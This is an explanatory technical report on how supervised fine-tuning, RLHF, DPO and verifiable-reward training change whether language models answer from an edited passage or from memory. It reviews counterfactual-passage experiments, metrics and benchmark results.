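# How fine-tuning affects whether language models follow an edited passage

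## What is being tested, and how the models are trained

A language model that receives a passage and a question can take its answer from the passage or from parametric memory, meaning whatever its weights retained from earlier training. The two usually agree, so it is hard to tell which one the model used. Researchers therefore edit the passage to support a different answer and check which answer the model gives. Context reliance is the tendency to give the passage's answer in such a test. Experiments in this field measure whether fine-tuning (training a model further after its initial, general training) raises or lowers that tendency.

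An edit changes "Canberra" to "Perth" in the passage "Canberra is the capital of Australia and the seat of its parliament." The prompt contains the edited passage and asks for the capital of Australia. "Perth" is the passage's answer, while "Canberra" can only have come from memory, because the name no longer appears in the prompt. The model may also give both ("the passage names Perth, though the capital is Canberra"), refuse to answer, or give another answer, such as "Sydney". Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, built items like this one from existing question-answering datasets by swapping one name for another. In their opening example, the edited passage says the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of on Germany, and the model still answers "Germany". Other kinds of edit exist, and they give different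 results.

Unedited passages cannot show whether a model is reading the passage or recalling the answer from memory. If the passage contains "Canberra" and the model answers "Canberra", it could have done either. A model that ignored every passage would still be right on every question whose answer it already knew. A model could therefore score 95% on unedited passages both before and after fine-tuning, even if it relied on the passage in one case and on memory in the other.

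An edited passage can also give misleading results when the model doesn't already know the correct answer. If the model never learned Australia's capital, answering "Perth" from the passage shows only that it can read, since it had no competing answer to override. If it learned the common mistake that the capital is Sydney, then "Sydney" is its remembered answer, but a scorer looking for "Canberra" will count it as "something else". Experimenters therefore usually ask each question first without a passage and keep only the questions the model gets right, which form the known set.

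Gupta and Gupta (2026) use this method in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*. For their smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the pass without passages left 1,089 questions. They built this set once, using the model before their training, and reused it for every trained version. If they had rebuilt it each time, training that changed what the model could recall would also have changed which questions counted, and the comparison would have mixed the two effects. Longpre and colleagues instead kept the questions that a model answered correctly when given the original passage. A model can do this by reading the passage, so their filter provides weaker evidence that the model remembered the answer.

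### Three measures

Suppose the known set has 100 questions. Given the edited passages, the model gives the passage's answer on 45 questions and the remembered answer on 30. On the other 25, it gives both answers, refuses, or produces something else.

| Measure | Formula | On this count |
|---|---|---|
| Follow rate | passage answers ÷ all tested items | 45 ÷ 100 = 0.45 |
| Memorization ratio | remembered answers ÷ (remembered + passage answers) | 30 ÷ 75 = 0.40 |
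| Update rate | passage answers ÷ (remembered + passage answers) | 45 ÷ 75 = 0.60 |

The update rate is one minus the memorization ratio, so the two give the same information. The follow rate differs because its denominator includes the 25 responses that the other two exclude. If a model starts refusing more often, its follow rate can therefore fall while its update rate stays the same.

Papers use many names for these quantities. The memorization ratio comes from Longpre and colleagues, and the update rate is the main measure in Gupta and Gupta. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, report a "Contextual Reliance Rate", which is the follow rate. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) reports a "context-following rate", and *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) a "context follow rate". This report uses the three names in the table, whatever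 a given paper calls the measures.

Scoring rules also differ, mostly in how they treat a response that names both cities. Longpre and colleagues require an exact match, so they count such a response as "other". Gupta and Gupta check whether the generated text contains an answer, so such a response matches both. When they interfere with the model's internal activity, they instead count only responses that contain the passage's answer and not the other one, over the fixed known set.

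These numbers don't measure how good a model is, because researchers disagree about what it should do. Longpre and colleagues think the ideal model gives the substitute answer, because a system that retrieves documents is useless if it ignores them. Pandere and colleagues think that when the passage is a one-sentence falsehood with no supporting evidence, the calibrated response is to answer from memory. Which view is right seems to depend on what the user wanted. Someone who asks what a contract provides wants the contract's terms, however odd, while someone who asks for the capital of Australia probably wants Canberra, even if the passage names another city.

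### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Every model in these experiments starts with pretraining. The model receives text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts the weights to make the token that came next more probable. Training minimises the sum of −log p(next token | all the tokens before it) over an enormous body of text. The result is usually called a base model, the term used in *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024).

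This objective rewards both copying and recall. A news story that introduces an unfamiliar official will probably use the name again, so copying from earlier text improves predictions. Recall helps when a text mentions a well-known fact for the first time. A base model given the edited passage is in effect continuing a document, and "Perth" is a likely continuation if the passage has just named Perth as the capital. The base model is not trained to consider what a user wants. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, call this gap between capturing the statistics of text and doing what a user wants an "objective mismatch", which later training methods attempt to close.

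*DeepSeekMath* (2024) divides fine-tuning methods into a source of training responses, something that scores them, and an algorithm that turns the scores into changes to the weights. A method's name often refers mainly to the algorithm. Whether "Perth" or "Canberra" earns credit depends on the responses and the scoring, so none of the methods below has a fixed effect on context reliance.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining, but the training data are prompts paired with example responses. The model is trained to assign high probability to each token of the example response. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, whose SFT data included about 13,000 training prompts with responses written by hired contractors. Chaudhari and colleagues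 describe SFT as behaviourist because the model imitates good summaries, for example, without anyone having defined what makes a summary good.

So the effect of SFT on context reliance should depend on the examples. If an example pairs the edited passage with the response "Perth", recall gives the wrong prediction and only reading gives the right one. Longpre and colleagues trained T5, an older Google model, on examples like this. They added edited passages amounting to a quarter of the original training set, and the memorization ratio fell from 27.1% to 1.9% on held-out questions whose answers also occurred in the training data. If the example instead pairs the original passage with "Canberra", reading and recall both give the right prediction, so the loss doesn't favour either. If the example has no passage, only recall can help.

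### Learning from preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the example response with a judgement. Ouyang and colleagues started from their SFT model, had it produce several responses to each prompt, and showed people between four and nine of them to rank. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The researchers then trained a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number r. Its loss on each pair is

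−log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred response pulls ahead. Once the reward model is ready, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses with a high value of

r(response) − β · log( p_new(response) / p_start(response) )

The subtracted term penalizes drift from the starting model. If training has made a response ten times as probable as it was at the start, the penalty is β times log 10, or about 2.3β. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it learned from, and because without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring responses. The penalty presumably also keeps the model's reliance on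 context close to the starting model's, unless the reward strongly favors changing it.

The reward could favour either the passage or the model's memory. The labellers for InstructGPT took truthfulness into account, and a labeller who knows the capital of Australia may well rank "Canberra" above "Perth", even if the passage says "Perth". But their form also had a box for hallucination, which included adding anything not in the input on tasks where the output should contain only what is there. "Canberra" would then count as a hallucination. The mix of prompts does not show which preference would win. Questions without supplied text made up 12.4% of the prompts used for the reward model, and questions about supplied text only 2.6%, though rewriting, summarising and extracting, which also depend on supplied text, added another 12.7%. Hardly any of these prompts can have involved a deliberate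 conflict between passage and memory, so a change in context reliance after RLHF is probably a side effect of preferences about other things.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs and does away with the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues begin from the objective above, reward minus drift penalty. The best possible model under that objective gives each response its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), up to a constant for the prompt. Solving for r gives

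r(response) = β · log( p_new(response) / p_start(response) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Two responses to the same prompt share that last term, so it cancels when one subtracts one reward from the other. What remains contains only the language model's own probabilities, and these go straight into the reward model's loss:

−log σ( β · log[ p_new(preferred) / p_start(preferred) ] − β · log[ p_new(rejected) / p_start(rejected) ] )

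Suppose the preferred response is "Perth", the rejected one is "Canberra", and β is 0.5, the value that Gupta and Gupta use. Before training, both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, about 0.69. If training raises the logarithm for "Perth" to 1 and lowers the one for "Canberra" to −1, the loss drops to about 0.31. Unlike SFT, which only raises the probability of the example response, DPO also lowers the probability of the rejected response, which here is the remembered answer. This directly trains the model to follow the passage, and swapping the two labels would train it to disregard the passage.

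This procedure does not require a person to compare responses. A script can write the Perth and Canberra pair from an edited passage and its original, and Rafailov and colleagues mention earlier work in which a language model produced the preference data from a written rubric. Gupta and Gupta trained on 4,500 pairs from ConFiQA, a dataset built around counterfactual passages. A result from synthetic pairs is evidence about the effect of DPO, not of human feedback.

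Most preference data have nothing to do with passages and memory, but small regularities in them can still affect how a model uses passages. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein, 2026) examines which passages a model tends to use, such as those that share many words with the question. On question-answering tasks, the effect of DPO broadly tracked the differences between the preferred and rejected responses in its training pairs.

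### Learning from checked answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program rather than a person checks each response, and the model receives a reward only if the response passes. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name in *Tülu 3* and applied the method to mathematics problems and to instructions where a program can verify compliance. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses the simplest form of the rule, with a reward of 1 if the response is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 if not. This is not human feedback, even though people may have written the reference answers.

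RLVR rewards answers that match the answer key. If the passage is unedited and the key is "Canberra", recalling the answer scores as well as reading it, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to use the text. If the passage is edited and the key is "Perth", only the passage's answer scores. Mathematics falls between these cases. A word problem states its own quantities, and a model that misreads them gets no reward, so training on such problems might encourage attention to the prompt in general. But we can't tell from the objective alone whether that habit would carry over to facts the model already knows.

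GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, is one algorithm for carrying out such training. The version in *DeepSeekMath* runs as follows.

1. The model produces a group of responses to the same prompt.
2. A reward model or a checking program scores each of them.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
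4. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, with a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

Suppose the model gives eight responses to the Canberra item, where the key is "Perth", and two are "Perth" and six are "Canberra". The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each "Perth" gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each "Canberra" about −0.58. If all eight responses are "Canberra", every reward and every advantage is zero, and the group contributes only the penalty to the update. GRPO can therefore only strengthen an answer that the model already produces sometimes, whereas SFT and DPO are given the wanted response. Sampling more responses makes it more likely that at least one matches the key. Gupta and Gupta sampled eight responses per prompt, and the DeepSeek researchers sampled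 64. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than other algorithms, because it compares each response only with the others in its group.

GRPO does not fix where the reward comes from, so it is not the same as RLVR, though people often use the terms interchangeably. The DeepSeek researchers used a learned reward model in their original experiments. Checked rewards also vary widely. One of Gupta and Gupta's GRPO runs rewarded word overlap with the reference answer on ordinary questions, and another rewarded the counterfactual passage's answer.

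A released instruct model, the kind most people use, has typically been trained with several of these methods in sequence. If it relies on passages less than its base model does, comparing the two doesn't show which steps caused the difference. Lambert and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and released the version from each stage, so other researchers can compare the stages by testing each version on the same edited passages.

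### Attention heads

Some experiments examine the model's internal workings as well as its answers. These language models are stacks of layers, and each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel to move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it. The weights add up to one, and the head combines information from those tokens in proportion to them. When the model is about to name the capital, a head that puts most of its weight on "Perth" in the passage can make "Perth" a more likely answer.

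Researchers can read these weights directly. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) reports an experiment with prompts that contained a false claim. For each attention head, the researchers added up the weight that the last token of the prompt put on the words of the claim. In all ten models, the average share of weight on the claim was higher for questions that the model then answered wrongly. This correlation does not show that the attention caused the errors.

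Pandere and colleagues distinguish context heads, which push the model towards the answer in the prompt, from memory heads, which push it towards the answer in the weights. They place each head on a scale from +1 (purely context) to −1 (purely memory), and many heads do some of both. To test whether these heads causally affect the model's answers, they suppressed the five strongest context heads in three base models. The follow rate fell by 0.83 in Gemma, 0.41 in Qwen and 0.31 in Llama, while suppressing five randomly chosen late-layer heads left it essentially unchanged. Suppressing the five strongest memory heads raised the follow rate by only 0.04 to 0.25.

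## Ways of editing a passage and what each does to the result

In 2021, researchers who swapped one name in a passage found that models often still gave the remembered answer. By 2023, another group using a different kind of edit had found that models nearly always gave the passage's answer. The two studies differed in their models, passages, choice of questions and how the researchers trained the models before testing. Each of these can change the result a lot, so a comparison of training methods has to hold the others fixed.

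### Swapping one name

Longpre and colleagues automated the swap so they could apply it to whole datasets. Their program runs a named-entity recogniser, software that finds names, dates and quantities, on the correct answer to each question. It keeps the question if the answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location. It then looks up the answer's other names in Wikidata, a public database, and replaces every occurrence of the answer in the passage.

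The replacement can come from several sources. One question is whom you meet at the gates of heaven, and in the original passage Saint Peter guards them.

| Substitution | Source of the new name | Example | Judged fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Another answer of the same type in the dataset | Mary Quant | 84% |
| Popularity | A Wikidata entity of the same type, chosen by its Wikipedia page views | John Wayne | 98% |
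| Type swap | An answer of a different type | the United Nations | 16% |
| Alias | Another name for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% |

The researchers graded 80 to 100 examples of each kind by hand and judged 98% of the unedited passages fluent. They also marked the words in each passage that answered the question. These matched the intended answer in 91% of original passages and 82% of corpus substitutions, so even a careful human reader would not have scored 100% on the edited set.

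The main model was T5, fine-tuned on either Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, or NewsQA, a collection of questions about news articles. During fine-tuning, T5 received each question with a single passage chosen by a search program, and that passage did not always contain the answer. At test time, it received either the correct passage or the swapped version.

The model fine-tuned on Natural Questions had a memorization ratio of 29.5% on its training questions, 27.1% on held-out questions with familiar answers, and only 1.5% on held-out questions with new answers. So most of the memory that competed with the passage seems to have come from fine-tuning rather than pretraining. But the 1.5% is hard to interpret because that group probably includes many questions that T5 could answer only by reading the passage. The NewsQA model was much worse, giving the original answer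 up to 75% of the time.

The memorization ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% for the smallest T5 (60 million parameters) to at least 50% for the largest (11 billion), both on training questions and on held-out questions with familiar answers. The kind of swap mattered too. When a name replaced a date or number, T5 gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. It's hard to call that a failure, since a passage with a person's name where a year belongs is obviously damaged.

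Longpre and colleagues also tested a RoBERTa model that can only select words from the passage, so it can't recall an answer that isn't there. Its memorization ratio was close to zero. But on questions it had answered correctly before the swap, it chose an answer that was neither the original nor the substitute at least 15% of the time, and 27% of the time on NewsQA. The swap evidently makes passages harder to read, apart from any conflict with memory.

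### Many passages

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, repeated the experiment with models that read up to 100 retrieved passages at once. Most of their tests used Fusion-in-Decoder, a T5-based system that encodes each passage separately and then draws on all of them to write the answer. They kept the questions the model had answered correctly and replaced the answer in every retrieved passage with a random name of the same type. The table below shows their results on Natural Questions, with the earlier result in the first row.

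| Passages in training | Passages in the test | Original answer | Substitute answer | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Longpre and colleagues) | 1 | 17% | 47% | 27% |
| 1 | 1 | 10.1% | 61.1% | 14.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 2.7% | 53.1% | 4.8% |
| 50 | 50 | 1.1% | 50.4% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 100 | 2.4% | 64.5% | 3.6% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.1% | 71.3% | 1.5% |

In the last row, a model trained with 100 passages almost never fell back on memory, even when the test supplied just one, so the number of passages in the prompt can't be what suppressed the remembered answers. Chen and colleagues point to the quality of retrieval during training. The retrieved text contained the answer for 48.5% of questions with one passage and 88.7% with 100. During training, a model has to produce the answer from memory when the passages lack it. That happens much less often with 100 passages, so the model can learn to copy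 instead. Longpre and colleagues had seen the same pattern when they trained T5 on lower-ranked search results.

All of these models had gone through supervised fine-tuning for question answering. Changing how often the training passages contained the answer lowered the memorization ratio from 14.1% to under 4%, and from 34.8% to 8.5% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

The table also shows why one measure is not enough. The model trained and tested with 50 passages had a lower memorization ratio than the one trained and tested with one passage (2.1% compared with 14.1%), but its follow rate was also lower (50.4% compared with 61.1%). With 50 passages, the model gave almost no remembered answers but many more answers that matched neither source. Each row has its own set of correctly answered questions, so small differences mean little, but an 11-point fall in the follow rate is hard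 to explain if the model simply learned to rely more on its passages.

### Passages written for the false answer

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that crude swaps caused much of the reliance on memory. In one of their examples, the edited passage says that London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." The edit had replaced the capital's name but kept the monument and the country, which both identify Washington. The Canberra passage would have the same problem if it described Perth as a city built around Lake Burley Griffin.

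Their alternative was to write a new passage from scratch:

1. They asked a model the question with no passage and had it write out the background supporting its answer.
2. They chose a false answer and had ChatGPT write a passage in support of it.
3. A separate classifier checked that each text supported its own answer, and they discarded the item if either failed.
4. They gave the model its own background text as a passage and discarded the question if its answer changed.

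Xie and colleagues ran this on eight models with PopQA, a set of questions about named entities, and StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning. The models chose between the remembered answer, the false answer and "uncertain". Unlike most experimenters, they kept questions where the remembered answer was wrong, reasoning that a wrong answer is also in the weights.

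On PopQA, the models tended to keep the remembered answer when the passage had a swapped name, especially the three commercial models (ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2). The same models mostly accepted the false answer when the passage was written to support it. With two such passages in the prompt, the memorization ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4, 15.8% for PaLM 2 and below 5% for all five open models. Results varied more on StrategyQA, where the ratio was 2.6% for ChatGPT but 44.9% for Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model.

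Xie and colleagues found that a purpose-written passage was more persuasive than a swapped one to the same model, and they attribute the difference to coherence. This is plausible, but writing a new passage changes several things at once. One of their passages says outright that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France, cites an official government website, places the royal palace there and restates the town's status. A swap adds no new evidence. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether coherence, repetition or the appeal to authority made the new passage more persuasive. Comparing terse and elaborated versions of one false claim, as later researchers did for base and instruct models, separates some of these factors.

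Adding a passage that supports the remembered answer makes a model more likely to give that answer. With one passage supporting the remembered answer and one contradicting it, the memorization ratio on PopQA was 43.0% for ChatGPT and 58.4% for Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. Llama 2 7B's ratio was 33.3% when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came second. A result from a prompt with both passages is weak evidence of how the model would treat the false one alone.

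### Real documents

Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, used genuine, unaltered documents in their main experiment. They looked for questions that a model answered wrongly from memory, then gave it a document with the right answer. For example, one model answered from memory that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, but the answer in the document was cholera. They used six question-answering datasets and removed cases where the model's answer was compatible with the document.

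The chat version of Llama 2 7B kept its wrong answer in 1.6% of cases on average, and Mixtral-8x7B, a larger open model, did so in 2.2%. The rate ranged from 0.1% to 6.2% across the three models in the main comparison and all six datasets. The models gave the document's answer about 77% of the time, and most of their other answers were new mistakes.

These figures suggest that ordinary retrieval systems seldom fail because the model keeps its memorized answer. But they come from questions the model got wrong, the opposite of a known set. A model's wrong answer about Tesla's illness is probably easier to override than its right answer about the capital of Australia. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* gives some direct evidence of this from newer models. When the prompt repeated Llama 4 Maverick's earlier answer and then contradicted it, the model followed the contradiction on 83.0%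 of the questions it had got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. For the other four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was under five points. So the choice of questions might explain much of why the figures are low for some models and very little for others.

A model is more likely to keep its remembered answer if the edited passage still mentions it. For example, a document about the Super Bowl 50 halftime show says that Coldplay headlined and Beyoncé was a guest. A model that remembers Beyoncé as the main performer is more likely to keep that answer because the document mentions her. For Llama 2 7B and Mixtral, having the remembered answer in the document raised the chance of keeping it by 2.1 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

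Kortukov and colleagues then masked the remembered answer, and the rate at which Llama 2 7B kept it on SearchQA fell from 2.2% to 0.7%. When they added the remembered answer after the document, under the words "Unrelated text", the rate on the reading dataset SQuAD rose thirtyfold, from 0.4% to 12.0%. An editing program that replaces "Canberra" in four places but misses a fifth would accidentally create much the same condition. The model could then copy "Canberra" from the passage, which would look like reliance on memory.

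### FaithEval and newer models

Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, put three kinds of altered passage into one benchmark of about 4,900 items:

- Unanswerable passages (2,400 items) no longer contain the evidence for the answer. A language model rewrote passages from ten existing datasets to remove it. The right response is "unknown".
- Inconsistent passages (1,500 items) join the original text to an altered version that supports a different answer. The right response is "conflict".
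- Counterfactual passages (1,000 items) argue at length for a falsehood about school science, for instance that a branch floats because wood is magnetic. The model has to pick the passage's answer from three to five options.

Only the counterfactual part tests context reliance in the usual sense. It does not identify which facts each model already knows, and relies instead on the facts being widely known. The prompt includes an instruction to use only the passage, and a response counts as correct if it mentions the expected answer.

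Ming and colleagues tested 18 chat models, none newer than September 2024. They left out base models, which had done much worse in early trials. The best model from each of seven organisations scored between 30.3% and 76.8% on the three parts combined, and larger models were not reliably better. *HalluLens* (2025), a survey and benchmark of hallucination, identifies the counterfactual part as the one where models often reverted to common knowledge. The benchmark of Ming and colleagues is still in use, but a "FaithEval score" does not always include counterfactual passages. *Thomson* (2026), for example, uses only the unanswerable and inconsistent parts.

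Results from 2026 conflict with one another almost as much as the older ones did. *Three Regimes* tested five models on 450 PopQA questions, each preceded by one sentence stating a false answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Llama 4 Maverick did so on 94.7% of the questions about obscure subjects and 72.0% of those about famous ones.

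In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) got far lower figures from 39 open models. Their benchmark includes original and counterfactual versions of passages from ConFiQA, the counterfactual dataset that Gupta and Gupta used for training. Google's Gemma 4 31B gave the right answer for 85.5% of the original passages and 42.1% of the counterfactual ones. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, with its step-by-step reasoning switched on, scored 89.6% and 54.2%, and no other model in the study scored higher on the counterfactual passages.

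Gemma did not necessarily answer from memory more than half the time. It said "I don't know" for 13.3% of the counterfactual passages, and the scoring does not separate its remaining errors into remembered answers and misreadings. The drop from the original passages does not isolate the effect of conflict either, because memory helps with the originals. The two 2026 experiments also differ in their models, questions, instructions and passages. I suspect the single bare sentence accounts for much of the gap, but nobody has run the same models on both sets.

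### Why the results differ so much

*Three Regimes* proposes to explain the whole range of results by sorting experiments into three situations. In the first, a model sees one document and answers, and the outcome depends on the quality of the document. In the second, the document competes with the model's own answer, perhaps because the model has just given that answer, and the outcome depends on how well the model knows the fact. In the third, the model is instructed which source to use. On this account, Longpre and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both studied the first situation, and got different results because swapped passages are incoherent and purpose-written ones are not.

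The gap that *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* tries to explain is partly a mistake. The paper contrasts 47% of answers staying with memory in the 2021 experiment with 96% following the passage in the 2023 one. But Chen and colleagues list 47% as the share of *substitute* answers in the 2021 experiment, where the share of remembered answers was 17%, so the paper seems to have confused the two categories. The closest match for the 96% is ChatGPT's result on PopQA with two false passages, which excludes "uncertain" responses. On the same scale, the memorization ratios are 27% for the 2021 experiment and 3.7% for the 2023 one. Ratios of half or more do occur in the 2021 experiments, for example with the largest T5 on familiar questions and with the model fine-tuned on NewsQA.

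Coherence probably explains some of what remains. The best evidence is still the comparison by Xie and colleagues, who gave both kinds of passage to the same models. *Three Regimes* acknowledges that its experiments never varied coherence. The results of Chen and colleagues suggest that coherence isn't the whole explanation, because their passages had the same crude swaps and their best-trained models still had ratios under 4%. *Three Regimes* attributes this to the volume of evidence, but that can't explain the result for the model that trained with 100 passages and then saw only one.

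The paper's own experiments give stronger evidence on the other two situations. When a model had already answered the question in an earlier turn, GPT-5.5's follow rate fell from 98.4% to 84.0%, and Claude's from 99.1% to 85.1%. The prompt in the later turn also said that a new source disagreed, so the earlier answer may not explain the whole drop. Telling GPT-5.5 what it had said before, in a single turn, left its follow rate at 98.2%. GPT-5.5 also followed the false sentence less often when the fact was well known, at 71.0% for famous subjects compared with 94.6% for obscure ones.

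Instructions had the largest effect. All five models followed the false sentence essentially every time when told to use only the document. When they were told to use their own knowledge, with the same sentence still in the prompt, GPT-5.5 followed it 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6% and DeepSeek V3 70.8%. This complicates comparisons between training methods, because if fine-tuning makes a model better at obeying instructions, its follow rate will rise under the first prompt and fall under the second, even if there is no change in how much it relies on the passage versus its memory.

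Published results therefore vary for several reasons. Models relied heavily on memory when they had trained on passages without the answer, when the questions were close to their training data, or when swaps left clues behind. They relied little on memory when the passages were purpose-written or genuine documents, when they had got the questions wrong, or when the passages were bare assertions. Few of these experiments changed only one condition.

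### Control edits

A swap shows what happens when the passage supports a new answer. To interpret it, an experimenter also needs edits with a known correct effect. The Canberra passage could go through these versions:

| Edit | Passage | What a model that relies on the passage should do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Canberra is the capital of Australia and the seat of its parliament. | Answer "Canberra" |
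| Swap | Perth is the capital of Australia and the seat of its parliament. | Answer "Perth" |
| Paraphrase | Australia's parliament sits in Canberra, the national capital. | Answer "Canberra" |
| Deletion | The capital of Australia is the seat of its parliament. | Say that the passage doesn't name it |

Paraphrasing the passage measures how much rewording alone changes the model's answers. If 10% of answers change when the meaning stays the same, a similar rate after a swap is not evidence of conflict. Alias substitution is a small version of this control. When Longpre and colleagues replaced names with aliases, such as Saint Peter with Simon Peter, and accepted either name, T5's answer still matched neither at least 15% of the time. Strict scoring explains part of this, since 40% of a sample of 40 such responses were variants of the original answer that failed the exact match.

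The fourth step in Xie and colleagues' procedure has a similar purpose. They gave each model a text it had written to support its own answer, and on PopQA between 2.3% and 16.6% of answers changed anyway. Discarding those questions makes the later test cleaner, but it also removes the facts least firmly stored in the model, so models should be somewhat more likely to answer the remaining questions from memory.

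A false passage written for an experiment needs a control passage that supports the true answer and has the same writer, style and length. Without the control, a model that handles long generated text badly could look like one that resists false claims.

Deleting information tests whether the model needs the passage. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark that gives each question twice, once with the supporting fact and once without it. For questions that combine several facts, they replaced one necessary fact with an irrelevant one. For the others, a language model removed the key information or made it vague, and two postgraduate students checked the results, keeping 762 of 1,000 items in one set and 791 of 1,000 in the other. The researchers instructed the models to answer only from the passage and to say "I don't know" if it was insufficient.

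Of the 39 models, 35 answered without the evidence more often than they declined to answer with it. After the deletion, Qwen3.6-27B still answered for 45.3% of the original ConFiQA passages with reasoning on and 22.4% with reasoning off. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards may encourage models to answer without evidence, since it often scores "I don't know" as a wrong answer, but they didn't test this.

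Deletion and swapping can rank models differently. After the deletion, when the right response was to decline, Gemma 4 31B answered only 15.7% of the time, far less often than Qwen in reasoning mode. But after the swap, it gave the false passage's answer 42.1% of the time, compared with 54.2% for Qwen. A model that rarely answers without evidence can still fail to follow a passage that contradicts its training.

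Deletions can also leave clues behind. If the monument stays in the passage, the model may infer the correct answer from it rather than recall it. An edit can also remove the support for an answer while leaving the answer itself in the passage. Chen and colleagues changed a sentence about an American football team to say that the 1995 Bills "did not win" their division. Their models tended to keep answering with high confidence after edits of this kind. Because the year is still in the passage, the answer "1995" shows careless reading and is not evidence that the model remembered it.

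The intact and deleted passages should also belong to the same questions. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on intact passages from multi-step questions and deleted passages from single-step ones, and the model learned to tell the two datasets apart. It declined to answer 61.7% of single-step questions even with the evidence present, and answered 63.4% of multi-step questions with the evidence missing. When they trained it on both the intact and deleted passages for each question, those figures were 7.7% and 18.1%.

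## Human feedback compared with supervised tuning on answers about a passage

Three experiments compare models trained with and without human feedback on tasks where the prompt supplies a text. They measure how often a model gets the text wrong or adds things the text doesn't support. None edited the text, so they can't show which answer a model would give if the passage and its memory disagreed. RLHF did worse than supervised fine-tuning in the first experiment and better in the second. In the third, it made wrong answers more convincing without making right answers more common. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether the feedback involved checking answers against the text.

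### Invented information in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues evaluated their models on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. For each output, a labeller gave a quality score from 1 to 7 and marked whether it contained hallucinations. On closed-domain tasks, such as summarising an article or answering a question about it, labellers found invented information in 41% of GPT-3's outputs and 21% of InstructGPT's. The customers' texts were unedited.

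That comparison leaves out the model with only supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's January 2022 announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, gives figures for all three, combined across model sizes. It also gives their scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, which come without a passage.

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT (RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
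| Invented information on closed-domain tasks (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

InstructGPT's rate of invented information is 17.2% in the announcement and 21% in the paper. These figures may cover different versions of the model, since the paper has two RLHF versions, one with extra pretraining text mixed in and one without. With either figure, the SFT model invented information less than half as often as the RLHF model.

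On TruthfulQA the order is reversed, with the RLHF model scoring about twice as high as the SFT model. So RLHF seems to have made the model more accurate about the world but less likely to stay within a supplied text. Such a model might also answer from memory rather than from an edited passage, though neither measure tests this.

One likely reason for the higher rate of hallucination is that labellers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness when producing the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A summary that adds a useful fact from outside the article could therefore win a comparison during training and count as a hallucination in the evaluation.

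Labellers classed 27.4% of the SFT training prompts as closed-domain, compared with 19.4% of the reward model's, although they didn't check every prompt for this. SFT prompts averaged 408 tokens, compared with 199 for the reward model and 166 for reinforcement learning. A larger share of the SFT model's training therefore probably involved working from a long text.

The SFT model in the table was trained on the example responses for 16 passes. The RLHF models started from a different SFT model, which was trained on them for only two passes, with some pretraining text mixed in. This difference may explain some of the gap between 7.8% and 17.2%, so the figures don't show that reinforcement learning itself raised the rate.

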